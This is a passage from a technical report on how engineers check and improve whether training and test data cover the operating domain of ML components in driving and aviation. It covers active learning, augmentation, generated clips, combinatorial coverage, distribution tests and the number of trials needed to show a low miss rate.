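These curves show how closely a model's predictions match recordings, which is an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car and has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. More training data can improve the open-loop result without improving the closed-loop one. Naumann and colleagues let their models drive on two simulated stretches of highway and measured the average distance before the car left the road. This distance increased until the training set reached 256 hours and then stayed at around one kilometre, while the prediction error kept falling up to 8,192 hours.

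The likely cause is a gap in the dataset that more recordings of ordinary driving don't fill. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that has drifted to the edge. Once the model makes a small error, it is in a position that is rare in its training data, and its next error may be larger. Naumann and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the car steers back from the edge. A method called DAgger does this in rounds, by letting the model drive, adding the situations it reaches and the correct action for each to the training data, and retraining.

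Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, saw a milder version of the problem. They trained models for the carmaker Li Auto on up to 4 million short driving examples. Prediction error followed a power law, but the safety score in simulation rose quickly at first, and its growth slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. They concluded that further safety gains may depend more on which situations the data contains than on how much data there is.

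Baniodeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that failures in simulation kept falling as they scaled up. The difference may be because they enlarged the models along with the data, and because their models work from positions, so unrealistic simulated images could not affect them. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver, so their failure rate is not a collision rate.

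### Active learning

When a team has more recordings than it can afford to label, it can use the model to help choose which ones to label. In active learning, engineers train several copies of a detector on the images they have already labelled, run all the copies on the unlabelled images, and score each image by how much the copies' outputs differ. People label the highest-scoring images, the engineers retrain, and the cycle repeats.

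Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, tested active learning at NVIDIA on about 850,000 images that already had labels. They began with 100,000 images and added 200,000 in each round, chosen either by disagreement or at random. After one round, active learning reached a mean average precision of 70.9 out of 100, compared with 67.7 for random choice and 69.0 for a model trained on all the images. After three rounds, the two methods were almost level, at 69.5 and 69.2, because both had used most of the images. Active learning is therefore most useful when a team can afford to label only a small part of its images.

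Labeling effort also falls by less than the number of images does, because images that confuse a detector tend to contain many objects. In one comparison, the chosen images contained 29% more objects to label than random ones.

Haussmann and colleagues then tried the method on a real gap. Their detector had seen few pedestrians and cyclists at night. From 2 million unlabelled night images, active learning picked 19,000, and human experts separately picked another 19,000. The team held back a tenth of each set for testing and trained one model with each of the remaining sets. The figures show the improvement in mean average precision over the original detector:

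| Test images | Class | Experts' choice | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both sets | Bicycles | +1.4% | +5.9% |
| From both sets | People | +0.7% | +3.3% |
| From the experts' set only | Bicycles | +2.3% | +3.2% |
| From the experts' set only | People | +1.3% | +1.4% |

Active learning appears more than four times as good as the experts on the combined test. On the experts' own images, it is moderately better for bicycles and equal for people. Half of the combined test came from images that active learning had picked because detectors were uncertain about them, which favors a model trained on similar images. A separate set of night images chosen by neither the experts nor active learning would show how large the real difference is. The experts' one clear weakness was picking many frames from the same video, so they paid for nearly identical images.

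The new models all scored about the same as the old one on the team's original test set, which apparently contained too little of the missing condition to show an improvement.

Like out-of-distribution detection, active learning can miss a dark boar on an unlit road. If every copy of the detector fails to detect the boar, their outputs agree, so active learning doesn't select the image for labeling.

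### Relabelling and reweighting

Sometimes the missing condition is already in the dataset but isn't labelled as such. Visage Technologies notes that BDD100K contains images of people on kick scooters but has no label for them. A team that needs scooters could start by finding and relabelling those images, without collecting new ones. Better labels can also help where no class is missing, as they did in the study of retinal images described earlier.

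Engineers can also reweight the data. If they multiply the error on boar images by ten, a missed boar matters as much in training as ten ordinary mistakes. Oversampling has a similar effect and is simpler, because engineers show the model the boar images ten times as often.

Haussmann and colleagues tested a form of oversampling by letting active learning choose images it had already used as well as new ones. After three rounds, the training set had 700,000 entries but only 402,000 different images, because the hardest ones appeared several times. The model trained on this set scored 73.2 with fewer than half as many labelled images as a model trained once on each image in the full set of about 850,000, which scored 69.0. The score for bicycles rose from 55.6 to 65.3, while the score for cars, the easiest class, fell from 92.3 to 91.9.

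However, oversampling can't add variety, because it only repeats existing examples. If a dataset contains twelve pictures of boar, a model trained on each one a thousand times may memorise those twelve animals. Oversampling is therefore suited to conditions that are underrepresented in the dataset, but can't help with those missing from it.

Zheng and colleagues changed the balance with new real examples instead of copies. They added examples of two rare types of side-road manoeuvre that their model handled badly, while keeping the total size of the training set the same. Doubling the number of examples reduced the prediction error for these manoeuvres by 10% to 17%, and quadrupling it reduced the error by 23% to 33%.

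The power law that they fitted to their whole dataset has an exponent of −0.188, so doubling all the data should cut the average error by about 12%, and quadrupling it by about 23%. For these two manoeuvres, adding a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples reduced the error about as much as the power law predicts for adding millions of ordinary ones. The measurements compare predicted paths with recorded ones, so they don't show whether the car would drive these manoeuvres more safely.

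### Augmentation

Engineers who have clear images but no foggy ones can add the fog themselves. A common model treats each pixel as a mixture of the original colour and the colour of the fog:

foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, where t = e^(−k × distance)

The constant k sets how thick the fog is. The further away an object is, the smaller t becomes and the more the object fades into grey. To apply the formula properly, engineers need to know the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Simpler tools ignore distance and apply a filter to the whole image. In both cases the cars and pedestrians stay where they were, so the existing labels remain correct and the new images cost almost nothing to produce.

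*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such filters on a program that finds lane markings. The study trained the program on 2,000 real video clips, with and without an equal number of altered copies that imitated rain, fog and night, and tested it on 2,800 other real clips. The F1 score, which combines the share of markings found with the share of detections that are correct, rose from 0.458 to 0.483 in real rain, from 0.524 to 0.551 in real fog, and from 0.547 to 0.558 at night. These are relative gains of about 5% in rain and fog and 2% at night.

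On a smaller public dataset from Waymo, the filters were less reliable. The score in extreme weather was 0.378 without altered clips, 0.389 with one altered clip for every two real ones, and 0.369 with equal numbers. The whole test had only 144 clips, so chance may account for some of these differences. But too many altered images could also do harm, because the model may adapt to the filter instead of to rain. A filter can add streaks and dim the picture, but it leaves out the headlights reflected in a wet road and the spray behind a lorry.

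A camera filter also doesn't change the data from the car's other sensors. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and fewer of them return in rain because wet surfaces absorb some of the light. If a component uses both sensors, engineers have to alter both recordings consistently.

### Synthetic data

Engineers can also create whole scenes. In a traditional simulator, designers build streets, vehicles and people as three-dimensional models, and the software renders images of them. Because the software places every object, it can supply exact labels. Engineers can also simulate dangerous events repeatedly, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, without risk to anyone.

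A model trained on simulated images has to work on real ones, which look different in many small ways, such as their textures, lighting and camera noise. The content differs too, because designers decide how many simulated pedestrians there are and where they walk. If every simulated boar comes from the same 3D model, a detector may learn the features of that 3D model and miss a real animal. Engineers therefore usually mix synthetic data with real data. They can only tell whether the synthetic data helped by testing on real images of the missing condition.

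Generative world models, which learn from video how scenes look and change, can narrow the difference in appearance. Ren and colleagues adapted one such model, NVIDIA's Cosmos, with about 20,000 hours of driving video. To make a new clip, they turn the labels from a real clip into a moving sketch of lanes, vehicles and other objects. A language model rewrites the description of the scene, for example changing a clear evening to a foggy one. The world model then fills in the sketch to match the new description, and another model rejects about 3% of clips for visible faults. The objects stay where the sketch put them, so the original labels fit the new video.

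Generated clips did better than filters on the lane-marking test. Adding an equal number of generated clips to the same 2,000 real clips raised the score to 0.506 in rain, 0.572 in fog and 0.581 at night. These gains were about twice those from filters in rain and fog, and about three times as large at night.

Ren and colleagues also trained a detector that locates other vehicles, again with equal numbers of real and generated clips. The figures are average precision on real test clips:

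| Training data | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real clips | 0.280 | 0.265 | 0.285 |
| 2,000 real clips plus generated clips | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.321 |
| 20,000 real clips | 0.432 | 0.418 | 0.448 |
| 20,000 real clips plus generated clips | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.478 |

Adding generated clips to 2,000 real ones improved detection in fog by 16%, and adding them to 20,000 real ones improved it by 6%. Increasing the number of real clips from 2,000 to 20,000, without any generated ones, improved it by 58%. A team that can afford real recordings should therefore get them first, although adding generated clips afterwards still improves detection.

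In another experiment, Ren and colleagues trained a program to predict the car's path. Its error was 1.307 metres with 30,000 real clips. The error fell to 1.183 metres when they added three generated clips for each real one, and to 1.182 metres when they used 50,000 real clips instead. Adding 90,000 generated clips therefore reduced the error about as much as adding 20,000 real ones. The generated clips required no new driving or labelling, but the researchers acknowledge that generating video on this scale takes a lot of time and computing power.

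One result looks much better. Ren and colleagues improved detection by 55% by adding generated clips to 1,000 hand-labelled real clips, about the gain they would expect from 9.3 times as many real clips. But the generated clips were based on 52,000 other real recordings, labelled by software. Much of the benefit may have come from the variety of streets and traffic in those recordings, so a team with only 1,000 recordings probably wouldn't see the same gain.

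Small, targeted additions reduced errors in the situations they covered. The path-prediction program was weak at sharp left turns and around pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Ren and colleagues found 1,000 real clips of these situations, kept 400 for testing and added the other 600 to a training set of 135,000. They then generated variations of the added clips in different weather. When these variations made up about 2% of the training data, the error fell by 11% around vulnerable road users and by 7% on left turns, compared with training on the real clips alone. The average error over all driving barely changed, from 0.920 to 0.923 metres.

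Generated clips did not clearly improve detection in fog when the detector used six cameras instead of one. Its precision in fog was 0.320 without generated clips. It rose to 0.328 with one generated clip for every two real ones, but fell to 0.317 with equal numbers. These differences are small and may be partly chance, but the way the six-camera clips were made could also matter. The world model generates the front view first and then the other five views to match it, so any mistake in the front view can spread, and fog leaves few clear features to keep the views consistent. As the share of these clips grows, their faults may outweigh the variety they add.

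World models also learn from recordings, so they can lack examples of the same conditions that engineers want to add. Ren and colleagues note that generative models often handle rare events poorly because their training data contains so few. Their model can produce a video of a moose crossing a snowy street, but they report detection results only for vehicles and do not test whether such videos help a detector find a real moose.

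## What shows that a dataset covers its operating domain?

No single measurement can show that a dataset covers its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers can count the combinations of conditions in the data, compare how often conditions occur in the data and in operation, or check how close new inputs lie to the training data in the model's internal representation. These methods can reveal gaps, but they can show that there are none only if the engineers have correctly judged which factors affect the model's behavior.

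### Counting combinations

As the first section showed, Hawkins's traffic-sign example has more combinations of conditions and sign classes than images. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three each. Even if every image showed a different combination, the images could cover all the possible combinations only if at least 30% of those listed could never occur.

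Software testers often settle for less. They cover every pair of levels, such as high fog with severe damage, instead of every full combination. Rain and fog form 16 pairs, rain and ambient light form 12, and all the pairings of the six features add up to 183. Each image shows fifteen pairs at once, so about twenty well-chosen images could cover them all. The numbers grow as testers combine more features:

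| Features combined | Combinations to cover | Images needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 183 | 16 |
| 3 | 847 | 64 |
| 4 | 2,196 | 192 |
| All 6 | 1,728 | 1,728 |

Treating the class of sign as a seventh feature raises the number of pairs to 1,086, which a few hundred images could still cover.

Testers accept this shortcut because most software failures come from an interaction between only a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the corresponding measure for datasets, called t-way combinatorial coverage:

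coverage = combinations of t features found in the dataset ÷ valid combinations of t features

A dataset that contains 150 of the 183 pairs has a pairwise coverage (t = 2) of 82%.

Full pairwise coverage can still miss a dangerous combination of three features. Hawkins's experts were worried about obscured signs in fog and low light. A dataset might contain an obscured sign in fog by day, an unobscured sign in fog at dusk, and an obscured sign at dusk in clear air. It would then cover all three pairs but have no image with all three features.

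The measure also counts a pair as covered after one image, though a model seldom learns a condition from a single example. The rule suits ordinary software, where a faulty program usually fails every time it receives the same inputs, so one test is enough to expose the fault. For machine learning, researchers at Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also count how often each combination occurs. In a pilot study with several classical learning algorithms and one public dataset, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that an uneven spread of combinations could raise or lower performance, and that adding more data did not always remove the effect. Engineers therefore can't use these frequencies to predict how well a model will perform.

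Data that engineers choose for coverage also poorly reflects how often different conditions occur in operation. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with test sets that covered all combinations of two, three and then four categories. As the requirement became stricter, the test sets resembled the original data less, because rare combinations appeared as often as common ones.

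### Differences between two datasets

To calculate coverage, engineers have to decide which combinations are possible. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) avoid this by comparing two datasets with each other. Their measure gives the share of combinations in dataset B that dataset A lacks:

difference = combinations in B but not in A ÷ combinations in B

Suppose that a German training set contains 170 of the 183 pairs, and recordings from British roads contain 160, eight of which are missing from the training set. The difference is 8 ÷ 160, or 5%. In the other direction, the British recordings lack 18 of the 170 German pairs, or about 11%. For a detector that will work in Britain, the relevant figure is the 5%, and engineers can use the eight missing pairs to decide what to collect.

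Lanus and colleagues used the measure to predict how well a model trained on one dataset would perform on another. Engineers can also use it to compare the old and new training sets in both directions after an update, to see which combinations the update added and whether removing samples eliminated any. But the comparison doesn't reveal combinations missing from both datasets.

### Two million samples in a small domain

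Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test of full coverage because the component has only a few numerical inputs. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), 2026) studies VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. The team divided each input into ranges, or bins, which produced 55,296,000 combinations.

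Assuming that the other aircraft flies level and treating the nine possible values of the previous advice as one reduced the number of combinations to 192,000. The 1.97 million rows of simulation data filled 6,455 of these, or 3.36%.

The team then removed combinations that could not lead to a near-collision, which it defines as a separation of 100 feet or less. With ten seconds left and a maximum closing speed of 3,200 feet per minute, two aircraft can close a gap of about 533 feet, so the team can ignore altitude differences above 633 feet. It also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. The data filled 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. More than two-thirds of the combinations that the data had originally filled were among those removed.

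The simulations had a different purpose, so the low figures are weak evidence of what a planned collection could achieve. The method is useful in practice because it lists the empty combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulation runs.

The reductions need as much scrutiny as the final percentage. The previous advice is one of the system's inputs. If engineers filled all 76,416 combinations using only one value for it, they would not know how the system behaves with the other eight. Removing cases where the aircraft are separating assumes that the system won't give advice that turns them back towards each other. Stefani and colleagues treat coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety, since a filled bin shows only that somebody ran a scenario there, and the model may have behaved wrongly in it.

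### Comparing distributions

Tests of representativeness compare the proportions in a dataset with those expected in operation. They apply mainly to the test set. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) requires the test set to match the expected proportions but does not require this of training data.

A common choice is the chi-squared test. Engineers divide a parameter into bins, work out how many samples each bin should hold, and add up the deviations:

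χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

If the χ² total is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the test rejects the claim that the data follows the expected distribution. But χ² grows with the number of samples, so a large dataset can fail because of a very small difference. In a companion study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the test was applied to large simulation datasets and rejected the expected distribution for every parameter, including the time until closest approach, which the simulation had spread almost perfectly evenly, as intended. A very small dataset may pass simply because it has too few samples to reveal a difference.

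The team therefore turned to two measures of how large the difference is. With P as the expected share of each bin and Q as the observed share, they are:

Kullback–Leibler divergence = Σ P × ln(P ÷ Q)

Cramér's V = √(χ² ÷ number of samples)

Both measures are zero for a perfect match. The team rates a divergence below 0.15 and a V below 0.20 as "good" or better. A parameter passes if every bin holds at least one sample and both measures stay within a tolerance. The team gives "good" as an example tolerance.

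An invented dataset shows how lenient these criteria can be. Suppose that 90% of driving takes place in dry weather, 8% in light rain and 2% in heavy rain. Of 10,000 test images, 9,199 show dry weather, 800 show light rain and one shows heavy rain, whereas a proportional sample would have 200 images of heavy rain. The dataset still passes, with a divergence of 0.086 and a V of 0.14. The chi-squared test would have rejected it, because the total is 202 and the limit is about 6. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that requiring one sample per bin is too weak, and they want stricter tolerances for parameters that matter more to safety.

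The paper's published values of V also don't fit the formula. For the time until closest approach, V is 0.0013. With 1.97 million samples, χ² would be about 3, far too small for the rejection the paper reports. The paper's discussion mentions also dividing by the degrees of freedom (the number of bins minus one), which would explain the mismatch. With 100 bins, this division makes V about ten times smaller. Without it, relative altitude, which the paper rates "good" at 0.17, would fail.

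Relative altitude did fail the other measure. The data spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled about 90% of the bins, but most of it lay within 500 feet of zero, while the expected distribution was much broader. However, the team had assumed that distribution, and they point out that real encounters also cluster at small altitude differences, so the data may be closer to reality than the assumption. They recommend replacing the assumption with records of real air traffic.

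Even a target based on real records describes past operation, so it can become outdated as traffic changes. Testing one parameter at a time also can't detect missing combinations, such as rainy nights.

### Coverage inside the model

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. Engineers can use these features to assess coverage without naming conditions in advance. Out-of-distribution detection uses distances between feature lists to identify individual unusual images. Engineers might also use these distances to define coverage as the share of operational images that have a training image within a chosen distance.

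A dataset's measured coverage depends on how engineers draw the covered region. Stefani and colleagues review geometric measures that other researchers developed for input parameters, and they describe problems that would also arise here. A single outer boundary around all the samples includes any holes in the middle as if they were covered. If engineers instead draw a sphere around each sample, spheres with a large radius overlap, and the calculated coverage can exceed 100%. Estimating the density of samples at each point seems more promising because it can locate thinly covered regions.

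The harder problem is that the model learned its features from the dataset being examined. The dark boar that out-of-distribution detection misses would count as covered, because its features are close to those of empty roads. Measuring coverage in feature space relies on the model separating inputs whose differences matter, and the model is least likely to do so where training data is missing.

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) uses a learned representation to compare two datasets. Metric learning uses labelled examples to adjust the distances between samples, typically so that members of one class lie closer together. In the study, differences in coverage predicted classification errors better when metric learning was used. The method can use only distinctions present in the labels, so it would not solve the problem of the unlabelled boar.

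### A dataset for detecting runways

The Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset (LARD) shows how these checks work for a camera. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, developed it for a system that helps an aircraft to land. LARD is for the system's first stage, a machine-learning component that draws a box around the runway. A second stage then finds the runway's four corners, and a conventional program calculates the aircraft's position from them.

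The researchers began with the aircraft. Six parameters define a cone of permitted approaches:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point on the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical angle of the path | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Sideways angle of the path | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
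| Roll (wings tilted) | −10° to 10° |

The detector's input is pixels, so the researchers had to translate these ranges into properties of an image. They used the aircraft's position and angles to locate the runway's corners in a coordinate system centred on the camera, then used the camera's focal length to project those corners onto the image. The projected corners give the runway's expected position and size in the image.

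Geometry doesn't describe everything visible in the images, so experts also sorted the images' contents by relevance to the task. A runway's four-sided shape and main markings are essential. A control tower may help detection, but the detector must work without one. The colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference. Features such as cars or a central barrier indicate that the supposed runway is a motorway. A feature's category depends on distance, because the markings may be invisible from several kilometres away.

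The researchers also narrowed the ODD as they worked. They required standard runway markings, a fully visible runway and only one runway whose approach cone contained the aircraft. They then excluded bad weather and darkness because Google Earth Studio, which made most of their images, could not produce them realistically. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can. Narrowing the ODD to fit the data is legitimate as long as the aircraft doesn't use the component outside the narrower ODD.

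The dataset then had to meet four data quality requirements:

| Requirement | What it demands | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | Synthetic images resemble those from a real camera | Left for future work |
| Completeness | The data covers the approach cone and operational scenarios | Training positions span the cone, and airports come from around the world |
| Representativeness | Image properties follow the specified distribution | Training and test sets look similar, but few images show a large runway |
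| Accuracy | Labels mark the runway precisely | Software calculates the corners of synthetic runways |

Cappi and colleagues plot the aircraft's position, which accounts for three of the six parameters, and the points fill the cone. This is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, because the plot omits the other three parameters and random sampling rarely produces several extremes at once. If the parameters vary evenly and independently, the chance that all six fall in the outer tenth of their ranges is one in a million. Engineers who want images of such approaches have to generate them deliberately.

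The shortage of runways that look large shows why the translation into image properties matters. If engineers spread the distances evenly, they cover apparent size unevenly, because only about 7.5% of the images come from the last 0.3 nautical miles, where the runway looks at least ten times as wide as it does from 3 nautical miles. Some of the missing images can't exist, because the near end of the distance range conflicts with the requirement that the whole runway be visible. The aiming point lies 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, so an aircraft 150 metres from the aiming point has already passed the runway's near corners, and a forward-facing camera can't see them.

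To check representativeness, the researchers assumed that the test set faithfully represents the ODD and compared the training set with it. The same generator produced the training images and the synthetic part of the test set, so their similarity is weak evidence about real landings. Runways appeared slightly further towards the bottom right in the real test images than in the training images, apparently because the cameras were in the cockpit. The researchers couldn't compare distances directly because the real footage recorded only the time to landing. Coverage within the cone can't answer the most important open question for LARD, which is whether a detector that works on the synthetic images also works on real ones.

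### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to find out which methods could support certification. The results of their two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), appear in EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* of May 2024.

The consortium reviewed more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. These factors concern the ODD, the development process or other aspects of data quality. The researchers tested methods on small practice datasets, then on larger, familiar ones, and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and preventing collisions between drones and other aircraft.

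The methods produced useful information about tables of numbers and images, but not about speech. No method isolated any of the factors, let alone completeness or representativeness as a whole, and experts had to interpret every result. One reason is that most of the tools were designed for other purposes.

Gaps in a dataset can have different causes, which call for different responses. If a tool finds few images of dents in low light, its output alone does not show why. If inspectors took too few photographs in dark hangars, the team should collect more. If labellers missed dents that they could hardly see, the team should correct the labels. If inspectors always bring lamps, the ODD is wrong and the data needs no change.

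The consortium dismissed few methods outright. It recommended using the ODD to specify data before collection and the trained model to reveal problems afterwards.

The two DLR studies from 2026 measure completeness and representativeness separately, which is an advance on the methods that MLEAP tested. But they still rely on expert judgement to choose the bins, the combinations to exclude, the expected distributions and the thresholds. Stefani and colleagues describe their coverage study as a proof of concept. The component also has only a handful of numerical inputs. An image has no comparable short list, so a camera component would need a translation like LARD's before engineers could apply either method.

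### Can a list of parameters be complete?

A list of covered conditions is evidence that a dataset covers its domain only if the model behaves roughly the same way throughout each condition. Salay and Czarnecki propose borrowing a method from software testing, in which testers divide the possible inputs into groups that should produce similar behaviour and then try samples from each. These groups reflect the testers' understanding of the task, but a neural network may divide the inputs differently, and engineers can't read its divisions from its millions of parameters.

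Cappi and colleagues' 2020 standard describes a dataset of cats and dogs in which every cat sits indoors beside a food bowl and every dog is outside on grass. Counting the animals would reveal nothing wrong, but the model may learn to recognise bowls instead of cats. Checking more factors doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the study of enlarged hearts described earlier, more than 80 recorded factors did not explain why the model did worse on one group of patients with tubes and drains than on another. A dataset could cover all those factors and still lack examples of whatever made that group difficult.

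*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, uses "novelty" for data that lies inside the operational design domain (ODD) as written but would lie outside it if the description included a missing parameter. In its example, an ODD for take-off lists only speed and altitude. At 14,000 feet and Mach 0.3 (three-tenths of the speed of sound), the aircraft responds as it normally would at Mach 0.225. Both speeds are within the permitted range, so engineers could fill every bin of speed and altitude without learning that something else affects the response.

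Engineers cannot describe the world completely, and Cappi and colleagues note that even the list of conditions for a landing could be infinite. The list does need to include every condition that changes the model's errors enough to affect safety. Those conditions depend on the model. A retrained model may rely on different cues, so engineers have to check the list again as well as the data.

One reply to the objection is that engineers can extend the list whenever they discover a missing parameter. Adding four levels of snow to the traffic-sign example would raise the number of full combinations from 1,728 to 6,912, but the number of pairs only from 183 to 267. A longer list is therefore practical with pairwise coverage. But somebody must first discover the missing parameter, possibly through an accident.

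Engineers can also check the experts' list of categories against what the model relies on. Explanation methods estimate which parts of an image influenced a detection, and Cappi and colleagues propose comparing those parts with the list. If the runway detector relies on nearby mountains, it has learned a bias, and the team should change the data or the training. If it relies on tyre marks, which people also use, it must still work on runways without them. The comparison can reveal a cue that nobody listed, but only if the cue appears in the team's images.

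Engineers can take a random sample of real operation without first listing the conditions it should cover. If an unlisted condition occurs in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 10,000 images will contain about ten examples of it. But the sample may contain no examples of a much rarer condition, and engineers still have to notice that the ten images have something in common.

Salay and Czarnecki propose weighting coverage by risk, so that higher-risk inputs are better represented and the model makes fewer errors on them. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. Suppose a dataset covers three of four rain levels, missing only heavy rain. Its coverage is 75% by simple count. In the invented driving example from the first section, its coverage is 98% by share of driving and 71% by share of risk. If errors in heavy rain do three times as much harm, coverage by share of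 risk falls to 45%.

These weights require an error rate for heavy rain, which engineers can't measure without images of heavy rain. They have to estimate the rate or base the weights on exposure and severity alone. A hazard missing from the list receives no weight.

Salay and Czarnecki therefore also suggest a "coverage argument", in which engineers argue that safety-relevant cases are very likely to be either known examples or close enough to them for software to derive their labels, as when it adds snow to a labelled street scene. Errors on all other inputs would then not affect safety. Engineers need to list only what could lead to harm, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis, rather than everything a camera might see. They still have to test the model on these cases, because it may misinterpret a snowy image even when software can label it. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest a monitor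 that detects unfamiliar inputs during operation and triggers an emergency response.

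## How much testing shows that an update reduced the risk?

To show with 95% confidence that a component misses fewer than one stop sign in 1,000, a team needs 2,995 independent trials without a miss. Showing that a retrained model misses fewer signs than the old one can take less testing, because the team can run both models on the same recordings. Both results assume independent trials under the conditions of real use, and most test data does not meet that assumption.

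### Coverage and failure rates

Better coverage is indirect evidence that the risk has fallen, because new data helps only through what the model learns from it. In the Mcity experiment, a detector retrained with more examples of pedestrians and cyclists found about 2% fewer people.

A team that measures the miss rate before and after an update has direct evidence of whether the new images had any effect, so it doesn't have to assume that they did. The miss rate is only an indirect measure of harm, since radar or the driver may make up for a miss.

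### A test without failures

Suppose a detector misses a share p of stop signs, and each approach to a sign is an independent trial. The chance that it detects all of n signs is (1 − p)^n. With a miss rate of 0.1%, it would get through 1,000 approaches without a miss 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length proves little. The run has to be long enough that a detector at the limit would rarely survive it:

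(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.1%, this gives 2,995 approaches. For small p, the number is close to 3 ÷ p. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) applies the same bound to a lidar detector's false detections, where a limit of 1% requires 299 trials. The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate of 0.1% or more would pass at most one such test in twenty.

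If the team allows one miss, it has to add the probability of exactly one miss, n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), to the left-hand side. The required number of trials rises quickly:

| Misses allowed | Independent trials needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

The 2020 standard by Cappi and colleagues contains a simpler formula that works for any number of errors, but it is more conservative and requires about 5,990 trials when no errors occur.

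The team must choose its row before the test. If it plans for no misses, sees one at approach 2,500 and continues to 4,740, it has given a bad detector two chances to pass. Some statistical bounds stay valid however often the team looks at the results. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses one and finds that it increases the number of runs by only a small factor. It also calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

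A zero-failure test can also fail good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 approaches without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore accounts for two possible errors when choosing the test size, passing a bad component and failing a good one. This takes more trials the closer the component's failure rate is to the limit, as *CORE-RL* (2026) also found for learned control policies.

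### Video frames and independent trials

If a car photographs a stop sign 30 times, the team doesn't have 30 independent trials. A branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which it applies to groups of similar prompts:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per sign, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same sign. The correlation is 0 if a miss in one frame doesn't affect the chance of a miss in the others, and 1 if the detector always finds a sign in every frame or in none. With 3,000 frames, 30 per sign and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 3,000 ÷ 15.5, or about 194. If there are no misses, 194 independent trials support an upper limit on the miss rate of about 1.5%, fifteen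 times the limit the team would claim if it treated every frame as an independent trial. The correction is approximate, but ignoring the correlation certainly makes the limit too low.

Adding frames of the same signs hardly helps. The variance formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that, at a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same sign, one sign can never provide more information than two independent frames, however long the video. Ten frames already provide as much as 1.8 independent ones. A team with money to label 3,000 frames should take ten frames each of 300 signs rather than thirty each of 100.

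Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies an aircraft component that looks for "No Entry" signs at airports so that a system can warn the crew. The component confirms a sign if it detects it in at least six of 12 successive images. The safety objective allows it to overlook a sign in two taxi operations out of 10,000. Treating the images as independent, Pai calculates that a miss rate of up to 12.4% per image would meet this objective, and sets the requirement at 10%. Under the same assumption, a detector with a 10% miss rate has about a 5 in 100,000 chance of missing the sign in seven or more images and so overlooking it. But if the misses all fell on the same few signs, as in the stop-sign example earlier, a detector with that miss rate could overlook one sign in ten.

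Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated and uses the calculation only to set the requirement. To verify the requirement, a team would have to test whole approaches. Even to estimate the rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% confidence, Pai needs 26,393 independent samples, using a pessimistic bound that holds for any distribution.

Patel and Jung measured how much less conclusive tests become when a team counts whole recordings, rather than individual frames, as trials. They chose a threshold for rejecting uncertain detections under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it kept false detections within a limit under another, such as rain. Of 240 outcomes, 168 were definite when frames were the trials, but only five were when recordings were. The validation part of nuScenes, a widely used public driving dataset, has 150 recordings of about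 20 seconds each, which is too few to test even a 1% limit. Only 24 of them show rain in daylight.

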